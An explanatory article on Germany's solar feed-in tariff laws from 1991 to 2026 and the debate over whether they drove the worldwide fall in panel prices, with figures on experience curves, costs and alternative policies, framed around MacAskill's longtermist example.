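# Germany's Solar Feed-in Tariffs as an Example of Longterm Influence

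## The German tariff laws and the falling price of solar panels

A feed-in tariff is a fixed price that grid operators must pay, for a guaranteed number of years, to anyone who feeds renewable electricity into the grid. Germany's Renewable Energy Sources Act (Erneuerbare-Energien-Gesetz, or EEG) has required one for solar electricity since 2000, when it replaced a weaker law of 1991. The tariff made Germany the world's largest buyer of solar panels while they were still expensive. Panel prices have since fallen by well over 90 percent.

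People disagree about how much Germany contributed to that fall. The philosopher William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), counts the policy among the cases in which farsighted people changed the future for the better. His book defends longtermism, the view that positively influencing the longterm future is a key moral priority of our time. Peter McCluskey, who reviewed the book, drew on the same laws and price record but replied that panels were getting cheaper anyway.

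Photovoltaic (PV) technology turns sunlight directly into electricity, and a module is a finished solar panel. Engineers rate modules by their peak output in watts. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a kilowatt-hour (kWh) is the unit of electricity on a household bill.

### The Feed-in Law of 1991

The first tariff law grew out of a dispute over access to the grid. *A Struggle to Remake the Market* (Milder, 2022) reconstructs the dispute from government files and the papers of renewable energy advocates. A 1935 statute gave each West German utility sole control of the grid in its territory. The utility decided whether outside producers could connect and how much to pay them for their power. Most of these producers owned small hydropower plants. In 1988 there were about 3,500 such plants, which together produced 0.2 percent of the country's electricity. Some owners had switched off their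 turbines because the payments did not cover their expenses.

The two-page Feed-in Law (Stromeinspeisungsgesetz), in force from 1 January 1991, took that decision away from the utilities. They now had to connect producers of renewable electricity and buy their output at 75 percent of the average retail price for small hydropower and 90 percent for wind and solar. *The politics and policy of energy system transformation* (Jacobsson and Lauber, 2005) puts the 90 percent rate at about DM 0.17 per kWh, or roughly 8.5 euro cents. Producers did not have to negotiate a contract or win a tender.

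This was nearly enough for a wind turbine. Helmut Häuser, an engineer who had left an aerospace firm to promote wind and solar power, estimated in the late 1980s that wind power would break even at close to the 28 pfennigs per kWh that small consumers paid. The average price used in the law was lower because it included industrial customers. A research ministry programme added about 8 pfennigs per kWh for selected turbines, and several states gave their own subsidies. Wind capacity rose from about 20 MW in 1989 to nearly 490 MW in 1995.

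Solar panels, by contrast, needed a payment of up to DM 2 per kWh to break even, according to Häuser, about twelve times what the law offered. Germany had 1.5 MW of PV in 1990. A federal programme for 1,000 roofs, which paid 60 to 70 percent of the investment, had added another 5.3 MW by 1993. The government then let the programme lapse without a substantial successor.

Every party in the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, backed the Feed-in Law, but the push for it came from a smaller group of backbenchers in the governing Christian Democrats (CDU) and their Bavarian sister party, the CSU. Matthias Engelsberger of the CSU owned a small hydropower plant and presided over the hydropower owners' association. Erich Maaß and Peter Harry Carstensen of the CDU came from the windy north coast, and Maaß promised 15,000 jobs there. In 1988 the three filed a resolution for higher feed-in rates,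 and seventy colleagues signed at once, against the wishes of the party leadership. When the leaders stalled, the three threatened to seek support from the opposition. In 1990 Engelsberger, about to leave parliament, won a further resolution that obliged the government to legislate if the utilities did not raise their rates voluntarily.

German journalists have also credited a Green MP, Wolfgang Daniels, with a share in the drafting. In the mid-1980s, the Greens had proposed that utilities pay 70 percent of the retail rate for wind power, but the economics minister dismissed the bill as state direction of the economy. The same governing parties later passed a law setting the rate at 90 percent.

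Most supporters of the 1991 law had small hydropower in mind. Jacobsson and Lauber write that its drafters intended it mainly for a few hundred megawatts of such plants, and that the big utilities, busy taking over the East German power sector, hardly thought it worth fighting. Milder likewise concludes that the bill passed because it looked trivial. Engelsberger himself had told the Bundestag in 1985 that solar and wind energy were insignificant. Any foresight behind the law therefore had little to do with solar panels.

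The recorded motives are mixed, and the two histories weigh them differently. Both begin with the Chernobyl accident of 1986, after which opposition to nuclear power in West Germany rose above 70 percent. Milder treats that opposition and the utilities' control of the grid as the decisive background, and climate as secondary. Jacobsson and Lauber give climate a larger role. They note that Chancellor Helmut Kohl called it the most important environmental problem in March 1987, a parliamentary commission took it up, and a feed-in law was among the proposals that followed. The accounts are compatible if the commission made the idea respectable while the MPs who forced the vote argued for small businesses and regional jobs. In debate, a Social Democrat mocked what the bill would do for the climate as "the wiggling of a little toe and no more". Energy independence had mattered greatly after the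 oil crises of the 1970s, but governments then pursued it chiefly through domestic coal and nuclear power.

### From local schemes to the EEG of 2000

A small group of solar advocates had a theory of how panels would become cheap. Häuser described a vicious circle in which few people bought panels because they were expensive, and panels stayed expensive because few people bought them. A payment that covered the owner's full cost would attract buyers, factories would move to mass production, and prices would fall, so the payment for later buyers could fall too. A study by one of his former colleagues projected that the price of a 1.2-kilowatt system would drop from DM 25,000 to between DM 6,000 and DM 8,000 within a decade. Häuser calculated that 40,000 new systems a year would add less than a tenth of a pfennig per kWh to consumers' bills.

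Cities tried the idea before the federal government did. A 1989 change in the federal rules on electricity prices allowed utilities to pay renewable producers their full costs, and local activists petitioned their councils to require utilities to do so. Aachen was first, which gave the scheme the name "Aachen model", and several dozen cities followed, including Bonn and Nuremberg. The schemes added little solar power, but they kept a solar market alive after the 1,000-roof programme ended, drew new firms into the business, and gave campaigners evidence that the public would pay for solar power.

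Hermann Scheer, a Social Democratic MP, brought the cause into federal politics. He was the first president of Eurosolar, a campaigning association whose members included several dozen MPs. In 1993 Eurosolar proposed a programme to put solar panels on 100,000 roofs. Scheer's party adopted the proposal the next year, but Kohl's coalition rejected it. After the 1998 election the Social Democrats governed with the Greens, and in January 1999 the new coalition started the programme, which offered investors cheap loans. The response was weak at first, at 9 MW in all of 1999, because investors were waiting for a better tariff.

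The Feed-in Law tied payments to the retail price of electricity, which fell when Germany opened its electricity market to competition in 1998, reducing the income of wind turbine owners. The economics ministry favoured replacing the tariff with a quota system, which sets an amount of renewable electricity and lets the market determine the price. The coalition's MPs lost patience with the minister and introduced their own bill, which the Green MP Hans-Josef Fell helped write. According to Jacobsson and Lauber, the Greens in particular wanted to apply the model of the local cost-covering schemes nationally. They add that the high solar rate would probably have been impossible to secure if those schemes had not shown how many people were willing to pay. Parliament passed the bill in March 2000 as the EEG.

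The new law cut the link to the retail price and gave each technology a rate based on its own costs. For solar panels on buildings, the rate was 50.6 cents per kWh, six times the 1991 payment. The owner of a new system kept the starting rate for 20 years, without adjustment for inflation. The Feed-in Law had contained no such guarantee. The rate for new installations fell by about 5 percent each year, so a system installed in 2003 earned 45.7 cents for its own 20 years. This decline rewarded early buyers and pressed manufacturers to cut costs. The sponsors also hoped it would help the law survive a challenge under European Union state aid rules.

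Electricity consumers paid for the tariffs through a surcharge on their bills until the federal budget took over in 2022. Grid operators passed on the extra cost, and the law spread it evenly across the country. The total cost of the tariffs is a large part of the case against them.

The motives for the 2000 law are easier to document than those for the 1990 law, because the bill came with an explanatory memorandum. It gives three reasons for the special rates: conventional power plants leave their environmental costs to the public and to future generations, they receive large subsidies, and new technologies are stuck in a cycle of high unit costs and low production. The third is Häuser's argument. The Social Democrats also had industrial reasons. They feared job losses in the energy sector after liberalisation, and Germany's wind turbine industry was already the second largest in the world.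 Solar manufacturers had pressed their interests in the 1990s, when one of them, ASE, threatened to move abroad unless the home market grew. The metalworkers' union and the machinery makers' association supported the bill, while the Federation of German Industries opposed it.

In 1997 Kohl's government tried to lower the payments under the Feed-in Law. The proposal lost in committee by eight votes to seven, after farmers, metalworkers and church groups had demonstrated together.

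### The amendment of 2004

Even the rate of 50.6 cents did not quite cover the cost of a solar roof, so investors also needed the cheap loans of the 100,000-roof programme. Those loans ran out in mid-2003, and investment therefore slowed sharply in the second half of the year. The EEG also limited how much solar capacity could receive the rate, at first to a total of 350 MW, which parliament raised to 1,000 MW in 2002.

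Parliament responded with a stopgap law just before the end of 2003, ahead of the general EEG reform of 2004. From January 2004 a new small rooftop system earned 57.4 cents per kWh, about a third more than the old schedule would have paid. The law also removed the ceiling on total capacity, which had threatened to shut out latecomers. Milder dates the first fully cost-covering solar tariff to this amendment. A household or a farmer could now borrow from an ordinary bank against 20 years of known income. Milder gives Germany's PV capacity as 568 MW in 2004 and 49,047 MW in 2020.

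| Year | Tariff for a new small rooftop system (euro cents per kWh) | PV capacity in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | about 8.5 | 1.5 MW (1990) |
| 2000 | 50.6 | about 110 MW |
| 2004 | 57.4 | 568 MW |
| 2012 | 24.4 (January) | over 30,000 MW |
| 2026 | just under 8 | over 100,000 MW |

### The experience curve and Swanson's law

Häuser's expectation that panels would get cheaper with mass production has a standard mathematical form. The experience curve is the pattern in which unit cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Cumulative production means everything that manufacturers have ever made, as opposed to one year's output. The formula is

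cost = c0 × (X/X0)^(−b)

where X is cumulative production, c0 is the cost at some starting quantity X0, and b sets how steeply the curve falls. A doubling makes X/X0 equal to 2, so it multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). The percentage fall per doubling, the learning rate, is therefore 1 − 2^(−b).

With a learning rate of 20 percent, 2^(−b) is 0.8 and b is about 0.32. If a module costs $5.00 per watt when the world has made 1,000 MW, it would cost $4.00 at 2,000 MW and $3.20 at 4,000 MW. The price drop that Häuser cited, to between a quarter and a third of the starting level, would take five or six doublings of total production at this rate.

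Each doubling takes twice as much production as the one before. At the end of 2002 the world had about 2,400 MW of solar cells, so cutting the price by another 20 percent required roughly another 2,400 MW. Once the total reaches 100,000 MW, the same percentage cut requires another 100,000 MW. An order of a given size therefore lowers the price much more when few panels exist, provided that production causes the fall.

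For solar modules, the pattern is called Swanson's law, after Richard Swanson, the founder of the American manufacturer SunPower. The price falls by about 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative shipments. In today's money, a module cost between $30 and $40 per watt around 1980, about $6 in 2000 and about $1 in 2012. In 2024, Chinese factories were selling standard modules for around 10 cents per watt.

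Prices have not followed Swanson's law smoothly. Between about 2004 and 2008, in the first years of the German boom, module prices hardly fell because demand exceeded the supply of purified silicon. They then dropped steeply as new silicon plants opened and Chinese manufacturers expanded. Swanson's law describes prices, which include the seller's margin, while the experience curve in its strict form describes costs. In a shortage, prices and costs can diverge for years.

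### The tariff at the end of 2026

Germany is now debating whether new small solar roofs need a guaranteed tariff at all. The economy minister, Katherina Reiche of the CDU, says they are profitable without one, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Small rooftop solar to keep guaranteed feed-in payments under tentative coalition deal* (2026). In July 2026 the cabinet approved her plan to reduce the payment for new small systems from 2027 and abolish it three years later. She called the reform a paradigm shift, according to Deutschlandfunk's *EEG und Netzpaket* (2026). The interim rate would be 5.2 cents per kWh, according to *Einspeisevergütung 2027* on the regional news site inFranken.de, and existing systems would keep their current terms. Even without adjusting for inflation, 5.2 cents is less than the 1991 payment, which covered about a twelfth of what solar power then cost.

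The Social Democrats, who govern with the CDU and CSU, resisted, and on 30 November negotiators for the parliamentary groups announced a compromise. New rooftop systems of up to 20 kilowatts that start operating between 2027 and 2031 would keep the 20-year guarantee, and owners of later systems would have to sell their electricity on the market. Clean Energy Wire's *Q&A* (2026) reports that the chancellery then intervened and the negotiators withdrew the deal. Government sources said the compromise would have cost 20 billion euros more than the ministry's first draft, with most of the difference going to bioenergy.

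The European Commission's approval of the present scheme expires at the end of 2026. Without a new approval, new installations could receive no support from January, according to taz's *Einigung bei Energiegesetzen* (2026). Talks were still under way in early December, but dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP Hängepartie um Energiepaket* (2026) reported on 3 December that the Bundestag would not pass the energy package the following week.

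## The case that German support had a large worldwide effect

German electricity customers paid for the solar tariff, but manufacturers sell panels on a world market, so buyers everywhere got the resulting lower price. Admirers of the policy think this benefit abroad was far larger than the panels' effect on Germany's own emissions. MacAskill also credits the people behind the policy with looking far ahead.

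### Clean energy in *What We Owe the Future*

In Chapter 1 of his book, MacAskill addresses an obvious doubt about longtermism, whether anyone can predictably affect the distant future. He answers that people do so whenever they burn fossil fuels. Natural processes will take hundreds of thousands of years to return carbon dioxide to its preindustrial level. On the emissions path he considers most likely, the sea rises by about 0.75 metres by 2100 and by 10 to 20 metres over ten thousand years.

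Cutting emissions also helps people alive now. According to figures MacAskill cites, air pollution from fossil fuels kills about 3.6 million people a year and shortens the average European Union citizen's life by a year. He thinks the health benefits alone would justify rapid decarbonisation. Cheaper clean energy would also raise living standards in poorer countries. Leaving fossil fuels in the ground would lower the risk of what he calls unrecovered collapse, in which civilisation breaks down and never rebuilds. Progress in energy technology would make a long stagnation less likely. He calls decarbonisation a "proof of concept for longtermism" and uses clean energy innovation as a baseline for judging other longtermist work.

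In *William MacAskill*, a review for the *Intergenerational Justice Review*, Clover (2022) observes that most people who worry about climate change would agree with MacAskill on decarbonisation. That makes the policy easy to defend, but it also means that someone who cared only about the next few decades could support it.

The argument does not require solar panels to remain important forever. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation he co-founded, MacAskill said he had looked for cases of permanent technological lock-in and found approximately none. A civilisation with millions of years ahead of it would eventually switch to something better. The lasting benefit of cheap panels must therefore come from what they change in the meantime, above all how much carbon people burn.

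According to *Book review* on McCluskey's blog, Bayesian Investor, the last chapter of MacAskill's book gives two examples of longtermism at work. One is AI safety, the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing great harm, which MacAskill says he has seen go "from the fringiest of fringe concerns to a respectable area of research". The other is solar power, which, in McCluskey's paraphrase, farsighted Greens in Germany enabled to grow large enough to become competitive.

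Outsiders can check the German case because solar power has a price record going back decades. AI safety has succeeded in gaining researchers and respect, but nobody can yet measure how that will affect later generations.

### From German roofs to the world price

The argument that a German tariff cut emissions elsewhere has four steps:

1. Panels get cheaper as manufacturers make more of them, by about 20 percent for each doubling of cumulative production.
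2. Germany bought panels in large numbers when few others would, and so brought those doublings forward.
3. The lower price is available to every country, including countries that never subsidised solar power.
4. Most of the world's emissions come from outside Germany, so a policy in one fairly small country can prevent far more emissions abroad than at home.

The size of the effect depends mostly on how many panels other countries would have bought anyway. Germany had installed about 30,000 MW by 2012. If no one else had bought any, adding that amount to the world total of 2,400 MW at the end of 2002 would have doubled the total almost four times and cut the price by 57 percent. If other countries would have brought the total to 70,000 MW by 2012 without Germany, the same German panels would have added half a doubling and cut the price by only 11 percent.

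Germany may also have created some of the demand in other countries, as *The Economist* argued in a January 2021 article reproduced in Law in Action's *How Germany and China Saved the World from Fossil Fuels*. The global market for panels grew 30-fold between 2004 and 2010, as investors rushed to invest in Germany and countries that followed its lead. By 2012, a panel cost a sixth of its 2004 price. *The Economist* credits the German subsidies together with China's simultaneous rise as a manufacturing power.

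Growth in production cannot explain the whole fall in price. If each doubling of cumulative production cuts the price by 20 percent, a fall to one sixth takes eight doublings, or about 250 times the starting total. Cumulative production grew far less than that. Some of the drop came from the end of the silicon shortage.

### Nemet's history of solar power

The fullest version of the favourable account comes from Gregory Nemet, a professor of public affairs at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Statistical studies had attributed the fall in solar prices to larger factories and accumulated experience. Nemet suspected that they left out how knowledge moved between countries, so he interviewed 75 people in 18 countries. In *How Solar Energy Became Cheap*, Nemet (2019) concluded that the United States, Japan, Germany, Australia and China had each made a distinct contribution, in that order.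 He gave a shorter version in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Greg Nemet on Technological Change and How Solar Became Cheap*, saying that the United States created the technology, Germany built a market and China made it cheap.

According to Nemet, Germany borrowed much of its policy design. Japan had started a rooftop subsidy in the mid-1990s that covered half the cost of a system and fell to zero over ten years, and 200,000 households signed up. In the 1980s, California had guaranteed wind developers a high price for ten years, which drew about $2 billion from Wall Street. The EEG combined Japan's declining subsidy with California's guaranteed price and lengthened the guarantee to 20 years. Investors saw almost no risk, and some borrowed at around 2 percent a year. The German solar market quadrupled in the first year.

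Nemet also traces how German demand reached Chinese factories. Around 2001, a Chinese researcher who had worked in the solar laboratory of the University of New South Wales in Sydney went home to start a business. He spent six months raising $5 million, enough for a small production line in Wuxi. Buyers at a trade show in Germany doubted that a Chinese firm could make good panels until they learned that its staff had worked on the world's most efficient solar cells. Sales to Germany then justified larger production lines. When Germany raised its tariff in 2004, Chinese solar companies sold shares in New York and spent the proceeds on equipment from Switzerland, Italy and the United States. The Chinese government did not yet take solar power seriously. German engineers developed machines that automated panel production, and many of them moved to Wuxi to set up production lines.

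This is good evidence that German money helped build the Chinese industry, but weaker evidence about what would have happened without it, since interviews cannot show how many panels the same entrepreneurs would have sold elsewhere. Nemet regards the causes he found as candidates for later statistical work. Asked in an interview what would have happened if German utilities had blocked the tariff, he said that Spain, California and eventually China might have taken over Germany's role, but probably later.

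Nemet thinks the German law could easily have failed. Politicians told him the big utilities were too arrogant to believe solar power would ever threaten them. The law's supporters also kept heavy industry from opposing it by exempting energy-intensive firms from most of the cost and charging households instead. He considers this unfair to poorer households, which spend a larger share of their income on energy, but doubts the tariff would have lasted without the exemption.

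His claim about lost time is the boldest part of the account. The first commercial solar cell dates from the late 1950s, and Nemet counts about 35 years since then in which governments did little with the technology:

| Period | What happened, according to Nemet |
|---|---|
| 1958 to 1973 | Little effort until the oil crisis |
| 1981 to the mid-1990s | The United States cut its solar research budget by 90 percent, and Japan's rooftop programme ended the lull |
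| About five years after the global financial crisis | Many countries reduced their subsidies |

He guesses that better policy could have recovered about half of this time. Solar power would then have been cheap 15 or 20 years sooner, around when China's growth accelerated and it began building coal plants on a huge scale.

The last of the three periods is the least convincing, because the market was growing very fast around 2010. The long American lull better supports Nemet's view that progress depends on what governments do rather than arriving on a fixed date. Yet solar technology survived that lull in calculators, watches and toys, which suggests that it would also have survived without Germany but developed more slowly.

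### Judging a national policy by its effect abroad

Energy Transition's *How Germany helped bring down the cost of PV* (2016) quotes Hal Harvey, an American clean energy expert: "The Germans were not really buying power — they were buying a price decline." Ramez Naam, an American writer and clean energy investor, called Germany's early solar subsidies the most effective climate policy of all time in an interview on Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's newsletter. He argued that they built up an industry that was tiny and "ludicrously expensive", and so made solar power cheaper for everyone. Naam's ranking holds only if Germany caused a large share of the price fall.

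Johannes Ackva, who leads climate research at Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises donors, applies the same idea to climate policy in general. He wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the most effective climate actions often have no local effect in the short term. A government that counts only the emissions it cuts at home by a target year will therefore undervalue a policy like the EEG.

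In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Ackva described climate policy as a race between clean technology getting cheaper and what he calls carbon lock-in, where countries build coal plants and steelworks that will run for decades. He thinks the investments of Germany, California and a few other places changed the course of solar power for the whole century. If he is right about lock-in, making panels cheap even slightly sooner is valuable, because a country that can buy them before it builds a coal plant avoids decades of emissions. Cheap panels also remain useful if international cooperation on climate breaks down, because a country can buy them out of self-interest.

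Most economists would rather put a price on carbon than subsidise one technology. In a forum post accompanying the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Johannes Ackva on Managing Climate Change* (2023), Ackva replies that the price would have had to be impossibly high, citing an estimate that it would have taken about 700 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide to do for German solar power what the tariff did. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. A coal plant emits around one kilogram of carbon dioxide per kWh, so a price of 700 dollars a tonne would add about 70 cents to each kWh, compared with the 50.6 euro cents the EEG paid. Ackva puts the average carbon price across the world's emissions at most at about 5 dollars a tonne.

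The argument depends heavily on the benefit abroad, as the same figure shows. Paying the equivalent of 700 dollars a tonne is very poor value if one counts only the emissions that German panels avoided in Germany.

Adair Turner (2017), a former head of Britain's financial regulator, argues that tariffs are also preferable because a fixed-price contract removes most of the uncertainty for investors. Under a carbon price alone, investors must predict fossil fuel and electricity prices far into the future. They would demand a higher return for that risk, which would slow both construction and the fall in costs.

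These writers disagree about how far climate concerns motivated the policy. Energy Transition maintains that the Germans knew what they were doing, and quotes Hermann Scheer as saying in 2000 that Germany shared responsibility for climate change and should not think only of itself. Ackva says climate change did not motivate the early investments in renewables, and that environmentalists liked wind and solar power because they suited small, local systems. Nemet finds both motives, along with opposition to nuclear power. He notes that Scheer called solar an emancipatory technology that would free people from the big utilities. Scheer, at least, seems to have looked well beyond the next election and beyond Germany, but this doesn't show that he was thinking thousands of years ahead.

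### Whether another technology would have done as well

Although Ackva admires what the subsidies achieved, he told 80,000 Hours that solar and wind are "very far from an optimal energy technology", because their output varies with the weather and they take up a lot of land. He thinks technologies get cheap when the public supports them for long enough. With a different political history, the world might have had cheap nuclear power.

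If Ackva is right, German support was decisive for solar power, but similar support might have made a better technology cheap. Germany chose well if solar panels were always the most promising option, but in that case other countries would have had more reason to back them eventually, even if Germany had not.

Ulrik, a commenter who had worked in wind energy for over a decade, objected to Ackva's forum post. He agreed that favourable politics had helped wind and solar, but doubted that the same political effort would have made another source of clean electricity equally cheap. He thought the most likely alternative was the small modular reactor, a nuclear reactor designed for factory production, which still takes years to assemble on site. He also thought that most places could get about 90 percent of their electricity from wind and sun.

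They continued the discussion under the later post. Ulrik had found data for only one small reactor, and he estimated that its power cost about $127 per megawatt-hour, compared with $50 to $60 for wind and solar. If small reactors were deployed as much as wind or solar had been, he thought they would have a 30 percent chance of getting below $80 and perhaps a 5 percent chance of approaching the price of wind and solar.

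Ackva answered that he was thinking about whole energy systems over several decades. France built reactors in the 1970s about five times as fast as Western countries do now, and he attributed the difference to social choices. Because small reactors can run in winter and at night, their price should be compared with that of solar power plus seasonal storage and extra power lines, rather than that of a solar panel alone. He was not confident that small reactors would become cheap, but no country had backed them as Germany and California backed renewables.

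Ulrik accepted most of this, including the point about whole systems, and both thought small reactors were worth a bet. But he remained more doubtful that their costs would fall quickly. A megawatt of solar takes about 2,000 panels, by his estimate, while a single small reactor supplies more than 300 megawatts, so panel makers get far more practice from the same capacity.

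## The case that the effect was small or too expensive

McCluskey doubts that the German tariffs changed much, because solar power was coming anyway. Several economists and climate writers complain instead that Germany paid far too much for whatever the tariffs achieved.

### McCluskey's doubts

In a September 2022 review on the Bayesian Investor blog, McCluskey wrote that he saw conflicting evidence and felt confused. He accepted that German demand must have raised production and so made panels cheap sooner, but he thought the effect was small.

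He starts from the price record, in which Swanson's law shows fairly steady progress before the Greens acted. This seems to suggest that the trend needed no help, but *Brief Analysis on the Current Debate about Costs and Benefits* (Lechtenböhmer and Samadi, 2010), a study from Germany's Wuppertal Institute, stresses that a new technology gets cheaper mainly as more of it is produced, not as time passes. At a learning rate of 20 percent, halving the price takes about three doublings, which take about 15 years if production grows by 15 percent a year and a little over six if it grows by 40 percent. Prices would fit Swanson's law equally well in both cases, so the steady curve before 2000 doesn't show when the later doublings would have come without the tariffs.

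This reply assumes that production made panels cheaper, but cheaper panels also attract buyers. *Solarweltmeister Deutschland?*, a paper from the economic research institute RWI in Essen, attributes the surge in German installations up to 2010 partly to a worldwide glut of modules, which pushed prices down while the tariff stayed high.

McCluskey also says that production grew only "a bit faster" after Germany passed the law. Whether that is right depends on which years one looks at. *Germany's Energiewende* (Andor, Frondel and Vance, 2017) puts German PV capacity at 300 MW at the end of 2002, about an eighth of all the solar cells the world had made by then. The EEG had been in force for almost three years, but its effect on world production was still modest. Capacity then rose to about 6,100 MW in 2008 and 33,000 MW in 2012. In 2010 alone, Germany installed more than it had in all the years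 up to 2008. Looking only at production just after 2000 therefore leaves out most of the solar capacity Germany paid for.

His strongest point is that other countries would have bought enough panels for progress to continue, but some of that demand resulted from Germany's example. *How Cost-Effective Were Subsidies for Solar Energy in Germany?* (von Ditfurth and Rausch, 2025) says that the German model inspired similar schemes in more than 50 countries, with especially large ones in Japan and China. Japan also supports his point, however, because its rooftop programme of the 1990s came before the EEG. Governments that copied the German tariff might also have supported solar power in some other way without it. The copying means that Germany's influence went beyond its own purchases, but not that Germany was responsible for every panel sold under a feed-in tariff.

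Part of the progress came from the semiconductor industry and would have happened without any solar policy. McCluskey mentions Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Solar manufacturers did borrow chipmakers' methods for purifying silicon and cutting it into wafers. But chips improve mainly because engineers fit more transistors into the same area, and a solar panel can't shrink this way because its output depends on its area. The solar industry also needed its own machines for mass production, and Nemet found that German engineers developed some of them during the boom.

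McCluskey concludes that the world is probably adopting solar power "a year or two earlier" because of Germany, and he counts this as "a modest benefit from longtermism". He gives no calculation, so the figure is an informed guess.

He adds that the same panels would have replaced more fossil fuel near the equator. The British journalist George Monbiot had made a similar point in *The German Disease* (2010). He opposed solar tariffs in Britain but thought panels suited Africa, which has more sun and where most people had no grid connection. But the emissions a panel avoids also depend on which power plants run less. Pegels and Lütkenhorst (2014), in *Is Germany’s Energy Transition a case of successful Green Industrial Policy?*, assume that three quarters of the electricity displaced by German solar power came from hard coal.

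More importantly, a panel adds the same amount to cumulative production wherever it is installed. A sunnier country would have been a better place for it, but only if someone had been willing to pay. According to Energy Transition, Germany spent about 10 billion euros on solar power and 12.5 billion on development aid in 2014. German voters would probably not have agreed to nearly double the aid budget to put panels on African roofs. McCluskey himself says the issue may be small enough to overlook.

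### What Germany paid

RWI produced the best-known estimates of the cost. Frondel, Ritter and colleagues (2010) concluded in *Economic Impacts from the Promotion of Renewable Energy Technologies* that Germany's massive spending on renewable energy showed little long-term promise for the economy, the environment or energy security. They estimated the net cost of the solar modules installed between 2000 and 2010 at 65.5 billion euros, based on the difference between the tariff and the wholesale price of electricity over the whole guarantee period. Much of the money was therefore not due until the following two decades, although some German newspapers reported it as already spent.

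Lechtenböhmer and Samadi checked this figure in a study for the German Renewable Energies Agency, which promotes renewable energy. They found that RWI had overstated the output of the systems added in 2007 by half and had applied the highest tariff to every system built from 2005 on, including large ones that earned less. RWI had also left out a year of payments, which made its total too low. Correcting these and a few smaller points changed the result only slightly. Most of the reduction came from three further adjustments:

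| Step | Net cost of modules installed 2000–2010 (billion euros, 2007 prices) |
|---|---|
| RWI's estimate | 65.5 |
| After correcting data and assumptions | 61.8 |
| After subtracting the fall in wholesale electricity prices | 58.4 |
| After adding the value of electricity produced once support ends | 54.7 |
| After discounting future payments at 3 percent a year | 46.0 |

The adjustment for wholesale prices is questionable. Solar power pushes the most expensive plants out of the market, which lowers the price for everyone. But Lechtenböhmer and Samadi acknowledge elsewhere in the study that this moves money from power companies to consumers and does not make the country richer. Pegels and Lütkenhorst point to a transfer away from consumers. The tariff includes a profit for the panel's owner, which consumers pay but the economy as a whole does not lose, so the burden on consumers was larger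 than the cost to Germany.

RWI later raised its estimate for the same modules to about 82 billion euros, and Andor and colleagues give more than 110 billion for everything installed between 2000 and 2015. Even the lower totals are very large relative to the emissions avoided in Germany. Monbiot quotes an RWI estimate of 716 euros per tonne of carbon dioxide. Ellerman (2013), in *The Cost of Abating CO2 Emissions by Renewable Energy Incentives in Germany*, found that from 2006 to 2010 avoiding a tonne cost hundreds of euros with solar power and tens with wind.

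Bjørn Lomborg, a Danish political scientist who often criticises climate spending, wrote in Project Syndicate that Germany had committed 130 billion dollars to solar power and that this would postpone global warming by 23 hours by the end of the century. He took the total from researchers at Ruhr University, where RWI's Manuel Frondel also works, so it is probably not an independent estimate. Lomborg assumed that the panels would save about 8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year for 20 years and put the cost at about 1,000 dollars a tonne, although his own figures work out to closer to 800.

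RWI and Lomborg add that even these savings may not be real. The European Union caps the total emissions of its power plants and heavy industry and lets companies trade permits. If German solar panels replace coal power, the unused permits can go to a plant in another country. Lechtenböhmer and Samadi reply that governments set the caps with the expected growth of renewables in mind, and could not otherwise have agreed on such strict caps. This may be true of the later caps, but it is hard to prove.

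Neither these estimates per tonne nor Lomborg's 23 hours counts the emissions that cheaper panels prevented outside Germany. Andor and colleagues say that weighing the benefits was beyond the scope of their analysis. Yet the case for the policy rests almost entirely on those reductions abroad, and the European cap does not apply in India or China. The energy researcher Andrew Smith makes this point against RWI in *Photovoltaics in Germany* (energynumbers.info, 2010). He also objects that RWI divided the full cost by the tonnes saved to get one alarming figure and by the number of jobs to get another, 175,000 euros per worker. He compares this to charging a whole shopping bill first to the apples and then to the milk.

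### Whether a different policy would have bought more

David Keith, a Canadian energy and climate researcher, raised a more serious objection, because he judged the tariff by the goal its admirers care about. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he told a parliamentary committee in the 2010–11 session that it was an "extraordinarily ineffective way even to get to cheap solar". He also said that a country could decarbonise its electricity over 20 or 30 years for around 1 percent of GDP, so he was not arguing against climate policy. But he did not estimate what another route to cheap panels would have cost, and most of the fall in prices came after he spoke.

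Lomborg and Monbiot wanted governments to fund research first. Monbiot contrasts RWI's estimate at the time of 53 billion euros for the solar tariffs with the 211 million euros the German government spent on renewable energy research in 2007. He also argues that the declining tariff encouraged people to buy whatever panels were on sale rather than wait for better ones. Lechtenböhmer and Samadi answer that some improvements come only from making and using a product in large numbers, and that research budgets rise and fall with each government. The American cuts of the 1980s support the second point. Still, Germany could have spent far more on research without giving up the tariff.

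Von Ditfurth and Rausch tested another alternative, in which the government pays part of the purchase price instead of paying for electricity over 20 years. They used records of household systems below 15 kilowatts installed between 2012 and 2021. In their model, each household can buy now or wait for a better deal, so they could estimate from the timing of purchases how much people care about future income. For instance, many households rushed to install before a large tariff cut in 2012.

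Homeowners valued each euro of discounted future benefits at only 67 cents. They behaved as if they required a return of 8.7 percent a year after inflation, when market rates were 2 to 3 percent. The government was therefore promising them payments that they valued at much less than the cost. *Solar Installations in Private Homes* (Rausch and von Ditfurth, 2025) estimates that an upfront grant would have produced the same number of installations for 36 percent less, saving 2.7 billion euros out of 7.5 billion. If additional households had been equally easy to persuade, spending the full 7.5 billion on grants could have supported up to 50 percent more systems.

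The finding may not apply to the early boom, which ended before the data begin. Farmers and professional investors, who built many of the larger systems, may have valued future income more highly than homeowners did. Grants also have to compete for money in the yearly federal budget, which makes them politically vulnerable, as the lapse of the 1,000-roof programme showed. The tariff avoided this because electricity consumers paid for it.

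The argument that Germany wasted money is strongest for the panels installed after 2008. Monbiot quotes estimates that the panels installed up to that year cost about 35 billion euros, roughly a third of the later total of 110 billion. These earlier panels came early on the experience curve, when each order did the most to lower future prices. The rest of the money supported a market that was also growing quickly in other countries. Germany could probably have cut the tariff faster from 2009 and kept much of the worldwide benefit.

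### Whether it was a success for longtermism

A policy can help the distant future without being designed to, but MacAskill's example is meant to show deliberate foresight. The sponsors' recorded motives are mixed, and most concern outcomes within years or decades. Even Energy Transition, which is favorable to the policy, says the Germans thought they were building up their own industry.

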